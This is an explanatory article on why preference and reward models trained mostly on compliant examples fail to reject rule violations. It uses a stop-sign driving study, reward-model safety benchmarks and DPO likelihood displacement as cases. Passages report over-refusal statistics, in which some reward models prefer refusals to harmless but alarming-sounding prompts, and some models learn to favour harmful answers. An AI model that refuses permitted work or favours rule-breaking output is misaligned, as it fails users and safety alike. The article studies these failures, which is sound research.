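# Teaching preference models to reject rule violations when the training data contain only safe examples

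## Preference models, rules and the data they learn from

A preference model predicts which of two behaviours a person would choose. Engineers show people pairs of drives, robot motions or written answers, record which one each person picks, and adjust the model until its predictions match the picks. This method suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can describe, such as a comfortable ride or a helpful answer. Many systems that use preference models must also obey rules regardless of what the user prefers, but the people's comparisons used for training may contain no information about those rules.

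A passenger in a car approaching a stop sign may like a rolling stop, in which the car slows down but never comes to rest. The law requires a full stop. Suppose an engineer trains a preference model to learn this passenger's tastes but shows the passenger only full stops, some gentle, some abrupt and some well short of the line. From the passenger's answers, the model learns to give high scores to smooth braking and short waits. If the car's planner then proposes a rolling stop, which is smoother than any full stop and involves no wait, nothing in the training data prevents the model from giving it a high score.

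*A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) starts from this example, and at least one manufacturer has catered to the preference. In October 2020 Tesla released a setting that let some of its cars pass all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph instead of stopping, provided that the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists, had sufficient visibility, and faced no road with a limit above 30 mph. After two meetings with the US road-safety regulator in January 2022, the company decided to disable the setting in up to 53,822 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). Tesla knew of no collisions linked to the setting. Tesla designed this behaviour deliberately, but a preference model can learn it without anyone choosing it.

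### From choices to a score

For their stop-sign study, Karagulle and colleagues simulated a hundred trajectories that all obeyed the rule. They made fifty pairs, excluding any whose trajectories a viewer could hardly tell apart, and asked eight people which trajectory they preferred in each. They then repeated the fifty questions to check each person's consistency. Preference data for language models are collected in much the same way. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) paid workers to write messages to a model, read two candidate responses and pick one. The researchers dropped every comparison where the worker expressed the weakest available preference, so their data contain no ties, and they treated all remaining choices as equally strong.

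Each comparison therefore provides very little information. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) contrasts it with a demonstration, where the learner observes what the person does at every time step. Answering questions is also tiring, and Karagulle and colleagues found that even fifty pairs could overwhelm a participant. An engineer who can ask so few questions has good reason to ask about differences of taste rather than pairs for which the traffic code already determines the right answer.

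The standard way to turn choices into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each behaviour A a single number r(A), and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the gap between two such numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training looks for the scoring function r under which the recorded choices are most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

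L = −(1/N) Σ log P(chosen behaviour preferred to rejected behaviour)

where the sum runs over the N comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward. The function r can be simple or elaborate. In the Bradley-Terry version that Karagulle and colleagues fitted, it is a weighted sum of features of the trajectory; in a language model it is a large neural network that reads the text.

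Suppose the model scores a gentle full stop at 1.2 and an abrupt one at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives a predicted chance of 0.69 that the passenger prefers the gentle stop. If the passenger did choose it, this comparison adds 0.37 to the sum in the loss; if the passenger chose the abrupt stop, it adds 1.17. Training would then adjust the two scores to lower the total. If the same model scores a rolling stop at 1.9, the formula gives a 0.67 chance that the passenger prefers it to the gentle full stop. That figure looks as reliable as the 0.69, even though no passenger was observed choosing between a full and a rolling stop.

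*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, one number captures them, only differences in that number matter, and the choices are independent of each other. These assumptions often fail in practice. The single number is especially relevant here because it puts comfort and legality on one scale, so a behaviour that loses points for breaking the rule can regain them by being smooth enough.

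### Safe-safe and safe-violating pairs

A violation is a behaviour that breaks the stated rule, such as rolling through the stop sign. A compliant, or safe, behaviour obeys the rule, even if it is bad in other ways, such as a full stop that throws the passenger against the seat belt. Both behaviours in a safe-safe pair obey the rule, while only one does in a safe-violating pair. Safe-only training uses only safe-safe pairs, like the fifty above.

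The rejection rate is the share of unseen safe-violating pairs in which a model ranks the compliant behaviour higher. If it does so in 130 of 200 pairs, the rejection rate is 65%. Guessing would give 50%, and a lower rate means the model tends to favour violations. The accuracy figure usually reported for a preference model cannot replace the rejection rate, because engineers normally compute it on pairs held back from the same collection as the training data. If that collection contains only safe-safe pairs, the accuracy figure does not measure whether the model rejects violations.

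### Why the data hold so few violations

People seldom commit the violations that matter most. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) examined four large collections of recorded driving in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*. In each, at most 0.42% of road users came within two seconds of a predicted collision, and at most 0.12% passed too close to a pedestrian at a crossing. Crossing a solid line was somewhat more common, at 0.04% to 1.76%. Driving faster than 14 metres per second, roughly the urban limit, was more common still, at 0.84% to 6.34%.

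How scarce violations are depends on the rule, and rolling stops may not be scarce. A city count in Portland, Oregon, in 2006 and 2007 reportedly found that motorists came to a complete stop only 22% of the time. The exact figure deserves little weight because it is third-hand, from a newspaper article quoted on a cycling advocate's page, *Stop Sign Compliance*. Still, it would be rash to assume that ordinary drivers rarely roll through stop signs.

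Violations that do appear in recorded driving may also do harm, because they are unlabelled and a model trained by imitation treats them as examples to copy. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a model that learned by imitating expert demonstrations. It followed the UK Highway Code's safe-speed rule in at least 98% of cases under several ordinary conditions, but in 43.6% on icy roads. According to the paper, the demonstrations themselves did not always comply.

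Driving logs contain few moments when a traffic rule constrains what the car does. Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) observe in *RedLight-VLA* that most frames show a car keeping its lane at a nearly constant speed, so stops and junctions contribute little to what a model learns. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found this problem with stop signs in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. Two published driving models planned a proper stop before the line in only 10% and 0% of tests. The researchers trained them further on constructed scenarios that the logs lacked, adding stop signs, stop lines and crossing traffic to digital reconstructions of real junctions where necessary. The rates rose to 89.7% and 66.7%, though the test covered only ten approaches at two stop-controlled junctions. These were driving models rather than preference models,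 and they lacked examples of correct stopping. But a log with few stop-sign approaches is likely to contain few examples of either correct stops or violations.

The second reason for the shortage is that violations can be dangerous to produce. Nobody can responsibly ask drivers to run stop signs in traffic to train a model. Karagulle and colleagues note that real violations are not always feasible to produce in safety-critical settings, and that simulated ones may not be realistic. Harmful text is easier to collect, but reading it can be upsetting. Bai and colleagues, who asked workers to provoke their models into harmful responses, warned them about this and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. The first batch of data had 42,000 comparisons from the adversarial work and 44,000 about helpfulness. The second had 2,000 and 52,000, and the last had none and 22,000. Not every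 adversarial comparison is a safe-violating pair, because the worker picked the more harmful of two responses, and sometimes both or neither would have broken a given rule.

Finally, curators remove violations from the data. Kurenkov and colleagues recommend filtering undesirable driving out of some of the collections they studied. This is sound advice for training a model to imitate, but it removes the only examples that could have taught a preference model to reject the forbidden behaviour. Something similar happened to HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of comparisons between language-model responses. Its labellers could mark a pair "Neither response is valid", and Rho and Lee (2025) report in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that its makers excluded these pairs before training.

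### Unfamiliar pairs and the missing answer "neither"

An example is out of distribution when it is unlike those the model was trained on. A pair can be out of distribution because one of the behaviours is new, as a rolling stop is to a model trained only on full stops. It can also be out of distribution because the two behaviours have never been compared, even if both appear in the training data. For example, the data might compare rolling stops only with other rolling stops, never with full stops.

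The formula does not indicate when either case applies. Bai and colleagues compared their model's probabilities with people's actual choices and found them well calibrated when the training data concerned helpfulness alone, but they claim this only for data similar to the training data. On a separate test, their model agreed with the intended ranking 86% of the time and made a few confident mistakes. In the worst of these, it strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong answer about how US presidential elections work to one that admitted ignorance. The researchers had written the wrong answer, whereas every training example came from a language model. They suggest that this difference may explain the error, though it is a single case, chosen because it was the worst.

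A broader and more troubling result from the same work is that models trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. A model with no relevant knowledge should score near chance, so scores well below it mean that what the models learned from one kind of comparison led them to favor the wrong response in the other.

The model also has no option for "neither". Adding 100 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no particular score separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Rho and Lee add a threshold by letting labellers reject every response on offer. They fix the score of that "outside option" at zero, so a positive score means acceptable and a negative one unacceptable. If two responses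 score −2 and −3, Rho and Lee's formula predicts that a labeller would reject both 84% of the time. With the same gap of 1, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives only the probability that people prefer the first response, which is 0.73.

A person who declines to choose between two options may be unable to compare them, which *DPO Unchained* (2025), a paper on the choice theory behind preference training, distinguishes from rejecting both. A model's lack of evidence is a third case, and the predicted probability doesn't reveal it. A probability of one half means only that the two scores are equal, and the model may just as well predict 0.95 for a pair unlike any it has seen.

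### From a wrong ranking to an unsafe act

A wrong ranking can cause harm when a system acts on the scores. The simplest way to use them is to generate several candidates and carry out the one with the highest score, which language-model researchers call best-of-N or rejection sampling. Bai and colleagues most often drew sixteen responses at a time.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates can make rare errors common. Suppose each of a driving planner's proposals independently has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, and the preference model scores every violation above every compliant plan. The car would break the rule 1% of the time with one proposal and 15% of the time with sixteen, because it would choose a violation whenever at least one was available. Real models rarely score plans this badly, but experiments show an effect in the same direction. Rho and Lee found that the number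 of unacceptable responses selected more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from one to thirty-two.

Engineers can also use the score as the reward when they train a policy, the part of a system that chooses actions. The preference model is then called a reward model. Training shifts the policy toward actions that score highly. If the model overrates a rolling stop, the policy learns to make rolling stops and may no longer propose the full stop that a better preference model could have picked. Bai and colleagues saw significant failures of robustness when training pushed scores far above the range they had checked.

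A third use is to filter out any output that scores below a threshold. The scale has no natural zero, so someone has to set the threshold from other evidence, and no threshold works if violations score higher than acceptable outputs. In the numerical case above, any threshold that allows the gentle full stop, which scores 1.2, also allows the rolling stop, which scores 1.9.

### Predicting taste, recognising a violation, never choosing one

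Karagulle and colleagues want a preference method for driving to meet three requirements. It should capture what people like, rank rule-following behaviour above rule-breaking behaviour even when the data contain little rule-breaking, and produce a result that engineers can use to build a controller. A method that meets the first requirement does not necessarily meet the other two.

A more accurate preference model does not necessarily reject more rule violations. If a passenger likes rolling stops, an accurate model of that passenger ranks a rolling stop above a full stop. More data about the same passenger's honest choices would improve the model's predictions and lower its rejection rate. A poor rejection rate can therefore come from a model that predicts the passenger's preferences badly or from one that predicts them well, and better prediction would help only in the first case.

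Recognising a violation means checking one behaviour against one rule, which requires no knowledge of anyone's preferences. For the stop sign, a record of the car's speed and position is enough to tell whether the car broke the rule. A system that recognises violations perfectly may still commit one if all of its candidate plans break the rule and it has to carry out one of them, or if the component that chooses a plan doesn't use the results of the violation check.

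Whether a system ever chooses a violation depends on all its components and on how many choices it makes over its working life. With a preference model that rejects 99% of rolling stops, a car that faces this choice at ten stop signs a day would roll through one about every ten days. But a car whose planner can only produce full stops will never roll through, even if its preference model would rank every rolling stop first.

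## Testing a preference model on pairs that contain a violation

An engineer measures the rejection rate at the stop sign by collecting rolling stops that the model has not seen, pairing each with a full stop, and counting how often the model scores the full stop higher. The traffic code determines which stop is correct, so passengers don't have to answer any questions, and the test set can be far larger than the set of comparisons used for training.

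The test result depends on which compliant behaviour each violation is paired with. A rolling stop is easy to reject when paired with a gentle full stop, which is both legal and comfortable. It is much harder to reject when paired with a full stop that throws the passenger against the seat belt. Random pairing averages over easy and hard pairs, so testing the worst cases requires deliberately pairing the most comfortable violations with the least comfortable compliant behaviours.

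The engineer should also report the rejection rate separately from ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 76% of 900 safe-safe pairs and on 31% of 100 safe-violating pairs. Its pooled accuracy is 71.5%, which makes it look only slightly worse than an acceptable model, even though it fails to reject most of the violations. The rejection rate is not enough by itself either. A model that scores each drive by how long the car stands still would reject every rolling stop, but it would be of little use in predicting which full stops the passenger likes.

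### The stop-sign experiment

Karagulle and colleagues ran this test on two standard methods, which served as baselines for their own. Eight participants, six men and two women aged 25 to 35, had each judged the same fifty safe-safe pairs. For each participant, the researchers made ten random splits of these pairs, with 35 for training and 15 for testing.

Both baselines use a short list of numbers, or features, that describes each trajectory. The researchers took the trajectory's Fourier transform, which separates slow changes from fast ones, and divided it into five frequency bins. They then added a score for how well the trajectory satisfies a rule written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about how quantities such as speed and position change over time. The score is positive when the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative when it violates it. Their stop-sign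 rule requires the car to stop on the correct side of the sign, stay stopped, and never roll backwards.

The Bradley-Terry baseline scores each trajectory with a weighted sum of these features. The other baseline is a support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary between two classes of examples. For each comparison, the researchers subtracted the rejected trajectory's features from the preferred trajectory's and put the result in one class, and put the reverse subtraction in the other. The SVM learned a curved boundary between the classes. It classifies a new pair by which side of the boundary the difference between the two trajectories' features falls on, so it doesn't score trajectories individually.

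On unseen safe-safe pairs, the two methods had average accuracies of 75.7% and 76.7%. The one-point gap is not meaningful, because a single pair in a test set of fifteen changes accuracy by almost seven points. Predictions were less accurate for participants who answered less consistently when they saw the same questions again. Both methods reached about 88% in a second scenario, where the car approached a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but the accuracies in either scenario would not have alerted a developer to problems with violations.

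The researchers then simulated a hundred trajectories that broke the stop-sign rule and paired them with compliant ones. For one participant, they trained both baselines on the fifty safe-safe pairs and tested them on all hundred safe-violating pairs. They then added fifty of the safe-violating pairs to the training data and tested them on the other fifty.

| | Bradley-Terry | SVM |
|---|---|---|
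| Accuracy on unseen safe-safe pairs, average of eight participants | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Rejection rate after safe-only training, one participant, 100 pairs | 40% | 31% |
| Rejection rate after adding fifty safe-violating pairs, one participant, 50 pairs | 87% | 100% |

After safe-only training, both models ranked the violation higher more often than not. The Bradley-Terry model ranked 40 of the 100 pairs correctly, with an exact binomial 95% confidence interval of 30.3% to 50.3%. This result is borderline, since the usual approximate formulas put the upper end slightly below 50%, at 49.6% or 49.8%. The SVM ranked 31 pairs correctly, with an exact interval of 22.1% to 41.0%. Its result is clearly worse than a coin toss, even though one of its features was calculated from the rule itself. These intervals treat the 100 pairs as independent, but trajectories from a single simulator probably resemble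 one another, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The improvement after adding violations is too large to be explained by sampling error, although two of the reported figures cannot be simple counts. The Bradley-Terry model's 87% accuracy would mean 43.5 correct pairs out of fifty, and the SVM's training accuracy of 85.33% would mean 85.33 out of a hundred. Averaging over several runs would explain both figures, but the paper doesn't mention doing so for this test. If the Bradley-Terry model was right on 43 or 44 pairs, the confidence interval for its accuracy runs from roughly 73% to 95%, well above the safe-only result. The SVM's perfect score on so few pairs is still compatible with an appreciable failure rate.

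The researchers used the rule to decide the right answers for the safe-violating pairs, so the 40% and 31% don't measure how well the models predict the participant's preferences. They describe showing participants only compliant trajectories, so nobody knows whether this participant would have liked the violations. If the participant would have liked them, the safe-only models may have been predicting that taste quite well, and the added pairs taught the models to depart from it.

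The experiment is also very small, with one participant and one scenario, and the pedestrian crossing had no such test. The training and test violations came from the same simulator, so the 87% and 100% results don't show whether the models would reject a kind of violation missing from the simulator, or a real one. The fifty added pairs made up half of the enlarged training set, so a company with 100,000 safe-safe comparisons could not expect the same effect from adding fifty. Karagulle and colleagues caution that neither baseline guarantees the compliant choice in an arbitrary pair. Their own logic-based method scored 100% under both conditions because its construction guarantees that result.

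Despite these limits, the experiment shows that the failure can happen with standard methods and sensible features. The SVM that rejected 31% of violations had fitted 76% of the same participant's safe-safe comparisons.

### Language models trained to judge helpfulness

Larger tests of the same kind exist for language reward models. A typical safe-violating pair in these tests consists of a harmful request and two responses, one that declines and one that provides the harmful help.

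The clearest early result comes from preference models that Bai and colleagues trained at the AI company Anthropic in 2022. The models trained only on helpfulness comparisons scored far below chance on harmlessness. They were part of a series trained on eleven data mixtures, which ranged from all helpfulness comparisons to all harmlessness comparisons in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in each. The below-chance score matches the pattern in the stop-sign experiment, with about eight hundred times as many comparisons and much larger models.

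Training on helpfulness alone resembles safe-only training in that the data offer little reason to reject a violation. The match is not exact, because nobody had checked the helpfulness comparisons for violations. Workers picked whichever response helped them more, and some of the responses they picked may have broken a rule.

The confident errors on researcher-written answers in the same paper are weaker evidence because they do not isolate the effect of missing violations. That model was trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, and all three errors concerned honesty. Another test produced contrary evidence. Bai and colleagues scored a few thousand conversations from Bot Adversarial Dialogues, an outside collection in which people had labelled each of the system's replies as harmful or not. The harmful replies received significantly lower scores, even though the conversations probably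 differed a good deal from the training data. A model trained on some harmful examples can evidently recognise others from a different source.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used the public release of the Anthropic data to train 54 small reward models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. On pairs where refusing was right, the models trained on harmlessness did better than those trained on helpfulness, preferring the refusal in 95.8% of pairs about dangerous requests and 99.0% of pairs about offensive ones. But they also preferred the refusal when the request only sounded alarming. On such prompts from XSTest, a test set for excessive refusal, they ranked the proper answer above the refusal only 5.8% of the time. So in these models too, the far-below-chance result occurs in both directions, and a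 model may systematically misjudge whichever kind of comparison was missing from its training data.

Models trained on both kinds of data lost some of the single-purpose models' abilities. Tanwar and Atanasova took the pairs that at least one single-purpose model had ranked correctly and found that the mixed models also got 87% right for offensive requests, but only 43% for dangerous ones. Since the harmlessness-only models had been right on 95.8% of the dangerous requests, the mixed models must have ranked the refusal higher in fewer than half of the dangerous pairs. Including harmful examples in the training data therefore did not guarantee that these models would prefer refusals. The models, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, are tiny by current standards, and Bai and colleagues found that larger models cope better with mixed data.

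Published reward models had this problem too. *RewardBench* (2024), one of the first benchmarks for reward models, reports safety results by type of request. UltraRM-13b preferred the refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests and 21% of offensive ones, but it preferred the answer for 94.8% of harmless requests that merely sounded alarming. *RewardBench* attributes this to a focus on helpfulness with little attention to safety. That explanation is plausible but not a controlled finding, since UltraRM's training data included material from the Anthropic collection, which has both helpfulness and harmlessness parts. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite problem, preferring the refusal for 93% of dangerous requests but the answer for only 41.6% of the harmless ones. Its rejection rate alone would have made it look like one of the best models in the comparison.

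Two versions of a model called Zephyr come closer to a controlled comparison. According to *RewardBench*, they differ only in how their makers filtered the preference data. The earlier version scored 74.3% on the safety section and the later one 61.0%, a drop that *RewardBench* attributes to the removal of refusals from the data. Removing refusals of harmful requests can have a similar effect to removing violations, because either change leaves the model with fewer examples of the contrast between the two.

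Training without safety comparisons does not always push a model below chance. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before giving a verdict. Their starting model, with seven billion parameters, scored 71.9% on the RewardBench safety section. Further training on comparisons about mathematics lowered the score to 68.9%, and adding comparisons about code lowered it to 68.0%. Adding safety comparisons then raised it to 82.2%. Even after losing about four points before the safety comparisons were added, the model scored far above UltraRM (18%) and the stop-sign SVM (31%).

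Two differences may account for this. The model had been pretrained on a great deal of text about harm, whereas the stop-sign baselines were trained only on fifty comparisons. Also, a preference for correct proofs has little to do with whether a response helps someone build a weapon, but a preference for helpful answers can favor such a response, because the harmful answer is usually the one that does what the user asked. If this explanation is right, an engineer should worry most when people reward a quality in the safe-safe pairs that violations show strongly, such as the smoothness of a rolling stop.

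### What safety benchmarks for reward models test

Developers have since made safety comparisons a routine part of training, and benchmark scores have risen accordingly. How reassuring those scores are depends on what the test pairs contain.

The safety section of *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains 441 prompts, of which 284 are harmful. For these, GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and an openly available model without safety training wrote the harmful answers. The other 157 prompts sound alarming but are innocent, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For these, GPT-4o wrote both the proper answer and, when instructed to be over-cautious, the refusal that should lose. Including both kinds of prompt prevents a reward model from scoring well by always preferring the refusal.

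The researchers also wrote each response in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. Pairing every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons for each prompt. In three of these, the wrong response has the more attractive style, and the researchers call accuracy on these three "hard accuracy". These pairs are the closest language equivalent to comparing a comfortable rolling stop with an abrupt full stop. Across all subjects, the best model overall had an accuracy of 89.0% when style favoured the right response and 46.6% when it favoured the wrong one. A test set in which the compliant behaviour is also the more attractive one can therefore greatly overstate a model's ability to reject violations.

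Safety was nevertheless the easiest of the four subjects. Averaged over all nine style combinations, the twenty leading models scored between 78.9% and 95.7% in safety, compared with 51.4% to 71.4% in mathematics. Liu and colleagues observe that the two responses in a safety pair differ sharply, because one refuses and the other provides dangerous information, while a wrong proof may differ from a right one by a single step. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a model detects subtler violations. In driving terms, they measure whether a model can tell a full stop from running the sign at speed, not whether it can tell a full stop from creeping over the line at walking pace.

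*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to *RewardBench* that gives the reward model four responses to each prompt instead of two. For each of the 450 safety prompts, one response properly declines the request and three comply. The model has to rank the refusal above all three, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The researchers judged the responses using written criteria, a language model and a manual check of every example, and they avoided cases where users might reasonably disagree about what a model should do.

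The leading models in their results scored between 88.1% and 96.9% on this section. To score on a request, a model must rank the refusal above all three alternatives, which means ranking three safe-violating pairs correctly. Its rejection rate on individual pairs is therefore at least as high as its score. Modern reward models thus do not fail as badly as the helpfulness-only models of 2022 did, at least on the kinds of requests found in benchmarks. Most of the top scores came from models built for ranking. General-purpose chat models used as judges scored slightly lower, with 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89.5% for Claude Opus 4, both since replaced by newer models.

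These scores seem to depend on the exact wording of the inputs. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered inputs in ways that might occur in real use and found nearly all the reward models it tested fragile on safety. The weaknesses were far more pronounced with the safety prompts of RewardBench 2 than with those of RM-Bench, and for some models, including one with 72 billion parameters, the measured risk was several times higher. Two benchmarks can therefore both give high safety scores but differ greatly in how much weakness they can reveal.

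A section labelled "safety" also does not necessarily contain safe-violating pairs. *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests whether reward models can follow differences in style and taste, discards every safety example in which any response is a refusal. This is reasonable for its purpose, but refusals are the standard rule-compliant response to a harmful request, so a good score there is little evidence that a model rejects violations. The older benchmarks are still used to test that. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) relies on RewardBench and RM-Bench to evaluate new reward models.

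Benchmark scores also only loosely predict how the finished system behaves. Using four reward models and the language models trained with them, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between scores on RM-Bench and performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. With so few models, the 0.55 correlation falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model works best when it comes from the same model family as the policy it trains, and that a mismatch can make the results significantly worse. An engineer who picks the reward model with the highest score therefore still has to test the trained policy.

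### Harmful answers from training on two refusals

Some developers don't use a separate preference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model itself on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. With DPO, pairs of safe responses can produce violations in another way, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call likelihood displacement.

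The loss that DPO minimises depends only on the gap

ln π(preferred response) − ln π(rejected response)

where π is the probability that the model gives to a response. The gap can widen while both probabilities fall, provided that the rejected one falls faster. Since the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, whatever these two lose goes to some other response. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a polite refusal 50% of the time, a curt refusal 30% of the time and harmful help 20% of the time, and people prefer the polite refusal to the curt one. Training could move these figures to 25%, 5% and 70%. The polite refusal was 1.7 times as likely as the curt one and is now five times as likely, so by the measure that DPO uses, training has succeeded. The model now gives harmful help in most cases.

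Razin and colleagues first showed the effect in about the simplest possible setting. They trained models to prefer "No" to "Never" as a one-word response to a single statement. In the smallest model, which had one billion parameters, the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in the most affected case, while variants of "Yes" became more likely, even though the data contained no examples in which "Yes" was preferred.

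They then tried it on safety, using two chat models. They generated two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts and marked refusals as better than harmful answers. When both responses were of the same type, a reward model broke the tie. Because the models already refused most harmful requests, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Training on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. These figures are for the training prompts, and the drop on unseen prompts was similar. Breaking the ties at random made little difference.

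The theory behind these results attributes displacement to similarity between the two responses as the model represents them internally. As a language model processes a response, it produces a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, at each step. Let H⁺ be the sum of these embeddings for the preferred response and H⁻ the sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define a similarity score, which they call CHES, as

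CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

The first term is the inner product of the two sums, which is large when they point in the same direction. The second is the squared length of H⁺. A higher score predicts that the preferred response will lose more probability. The researchers tested this by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the groups with higher scores lost more probability in every case. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict how much probability was lost.

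This also suggested a remedy, which was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Refusal rates then no longer fell. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the drop returned when more pairs were kept. Low-scoring pairs tended to have one refusal and one harmful answer, so in effect the filter favoured safe-violating pairs. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two harmful answers tended to score high, and training on either type alone lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on all the pairs.

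*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) gives a more recent example of preference training that weakened refusals. All the trained versions that it compares with the original model refused toxic prompts less often than the original did. The main trained model still refused about 85% of them, so the damage was much milder than in the experiments of Razin and colleagues. Displacement is only one possible cause of the decline.

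A separate preference model cannot suffer displacement in this form because its scores do not have to add up to a fixed total. Lowering the scores of two full stops does not automatically raise the score of a rolling stop. The stop-sign failure must therefore have another cause, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other. Measuring accuracy on pairs of safe examples detects neither problem. In the example with polite and curt refusals, accuracy on pairs of refusals improves while the model becomes dangerous. To detect this, an engineer has to let the trained model respond to harmful requests and count the refusals, just as an engineer with a driving policy would have to count the full stops.

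## Finding out why the model prefers the violation

In a linear Bradley-Terry model, safe-only training cannot change the weight on a feature that marks violations. The model describes each behaviour A by a list of features ψ₁(A), ψ₂(A) and so on, and its score is a weighted sum:

r(A) = w₁ψ₁(A) + w₂ψ₂(A) + …

For each comparison, let dⱼ be the value of feature j in the chosen behaviour minus its value in the rejected one. The gap between the two scores is then the sum of all the terms wⱼdⱼ. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the choice the person made. Differentiating the loss for this comparison with respect to weight j gives

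∂L/∂wⱼ = −(1 − p) dⱼ

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to this gradient. Let feature j equal 1 for a violation and 0 for a compliant behaviour. Both behaviours in a safe-safe pair have the value 0, so dⱼ is 0 in every pair and the gradient is 0 at every step. The weight therefore keeps its starting value, whether that was zero or random, however many comparisons the engineer collects. The exception is when the engineer also penalises large weights, which shrinks a nonzero weight towards zero.

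The remaining features then decide the ranking. Suppose a model has learned a weight of 2 for comfort and 0 for violation. A firm full stop with comfort 0.2 and violation 0 scores 0.4. A rolling stop with comfort 0.7 and violation 1 scores 1.4. The difference is −1, so the model predicts that a person would choose the full stop with probability 0.27. Any violation weight below −1 would reverse the ranking. But violation weights of −5, 0 and 5 all give the same training loss and the same accuracy on unseen safe-safe pairs, so an engineer can't use either measure to choose between them.

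This happens whenever the violation feature is the same for both behaviours in each pair, even if it varies between pairs. For example, people might compare rolling stops only with other rolling stops. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, states that one version of the model that includes features has a unique solution if a matrix built from the comparisons and the feature differences has maximum rank. A feature that never differs within a pair adds a column of zeros to that matrix, so the condition fails. For language models, *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that learned scores support meaningful comparisons only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

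*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) illustrates the same problem with a toy world called Lavaland, whose designer expects a robot to meet only grass, dirt and a target. Since the training map contains no lava, the weight that the reward function gives lava has no effect on the robot's behaviour there. A robot that takes its reward function literally may later drive onto lava.

### Why the result can be worse than chance

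A zero weight on violations does not explain a rejection rate below 50%, such as the SVM's 31%. The rate falls below 50% when violations have more of the qualities that people like in compliant behaviour.

Suppose, for example, that the full stops in the training data last between one and six seconds, and passengers nearly always choose the shorter wait. A linear model learns a negative weight on waiting time, say −0.3 per second, which predicts their choices well throughout this range. A rolling stop involves no wait, so the model scores it better on waiting time than any full stop.

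The training data here did include a varying feature that identifies the violation, the wait time, which is zero if the car never stopped. The model learned a weight for it, but a straight line fitted to waits of one to six seconds cannot contain a sudden drop at zero. Even when every relevant feature varies, an engineer therefore still has to check what the model does outside the range of the data.

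### Support vector machines and neural networks

One might hope that a model able to fit curves would avoid this mistake, but the stop-sign SVM did worse than the linear model. For the vector d of feature differences between two trajectories, it computes

f(d) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖d − dᵢ‖²) + b

Here dᵢ is the difference for training pair i, yᵢ is +1 if the first trajectory won and −1 if it lost, αᵢ is a learned non-negative weight, γ controls how quickly a training example's influence fades with distance, and b is a constant. The sign of f(d) decides which trajectory the SVM ranks higher. Far from the training data, every exponential approaches zero, so f(d) approaches b. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) uses this to prove that the region classified as positive is bounded only if b is negative.

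Because Karagulle and colleagues gave the SVM every difference in both directions, the best value of b is zero. Falling back to zero sounds like having no opinion, but the sign of f(d) can remain the same all the way. Suppose a feature has a difference of zero in every training pair and a difference of s in a test pair. This adds s² to every squared distance, so every exponential shrinks by the same factor:

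f(d, s) = exp(−γs²) f(d, 0)

The factor is positive, so it does not change the sign, and the SVM, like the linear model, ranks the two trajectories exactly as it would without the violation feature. If the rolling stop is also more comfortable than anything in the training data, the largest remaining terms generally come from the nearest training pairs, in which the more comfortable trajectory was usually preferred. The resulting value may be tiny, but the ranking depends only on its sign.

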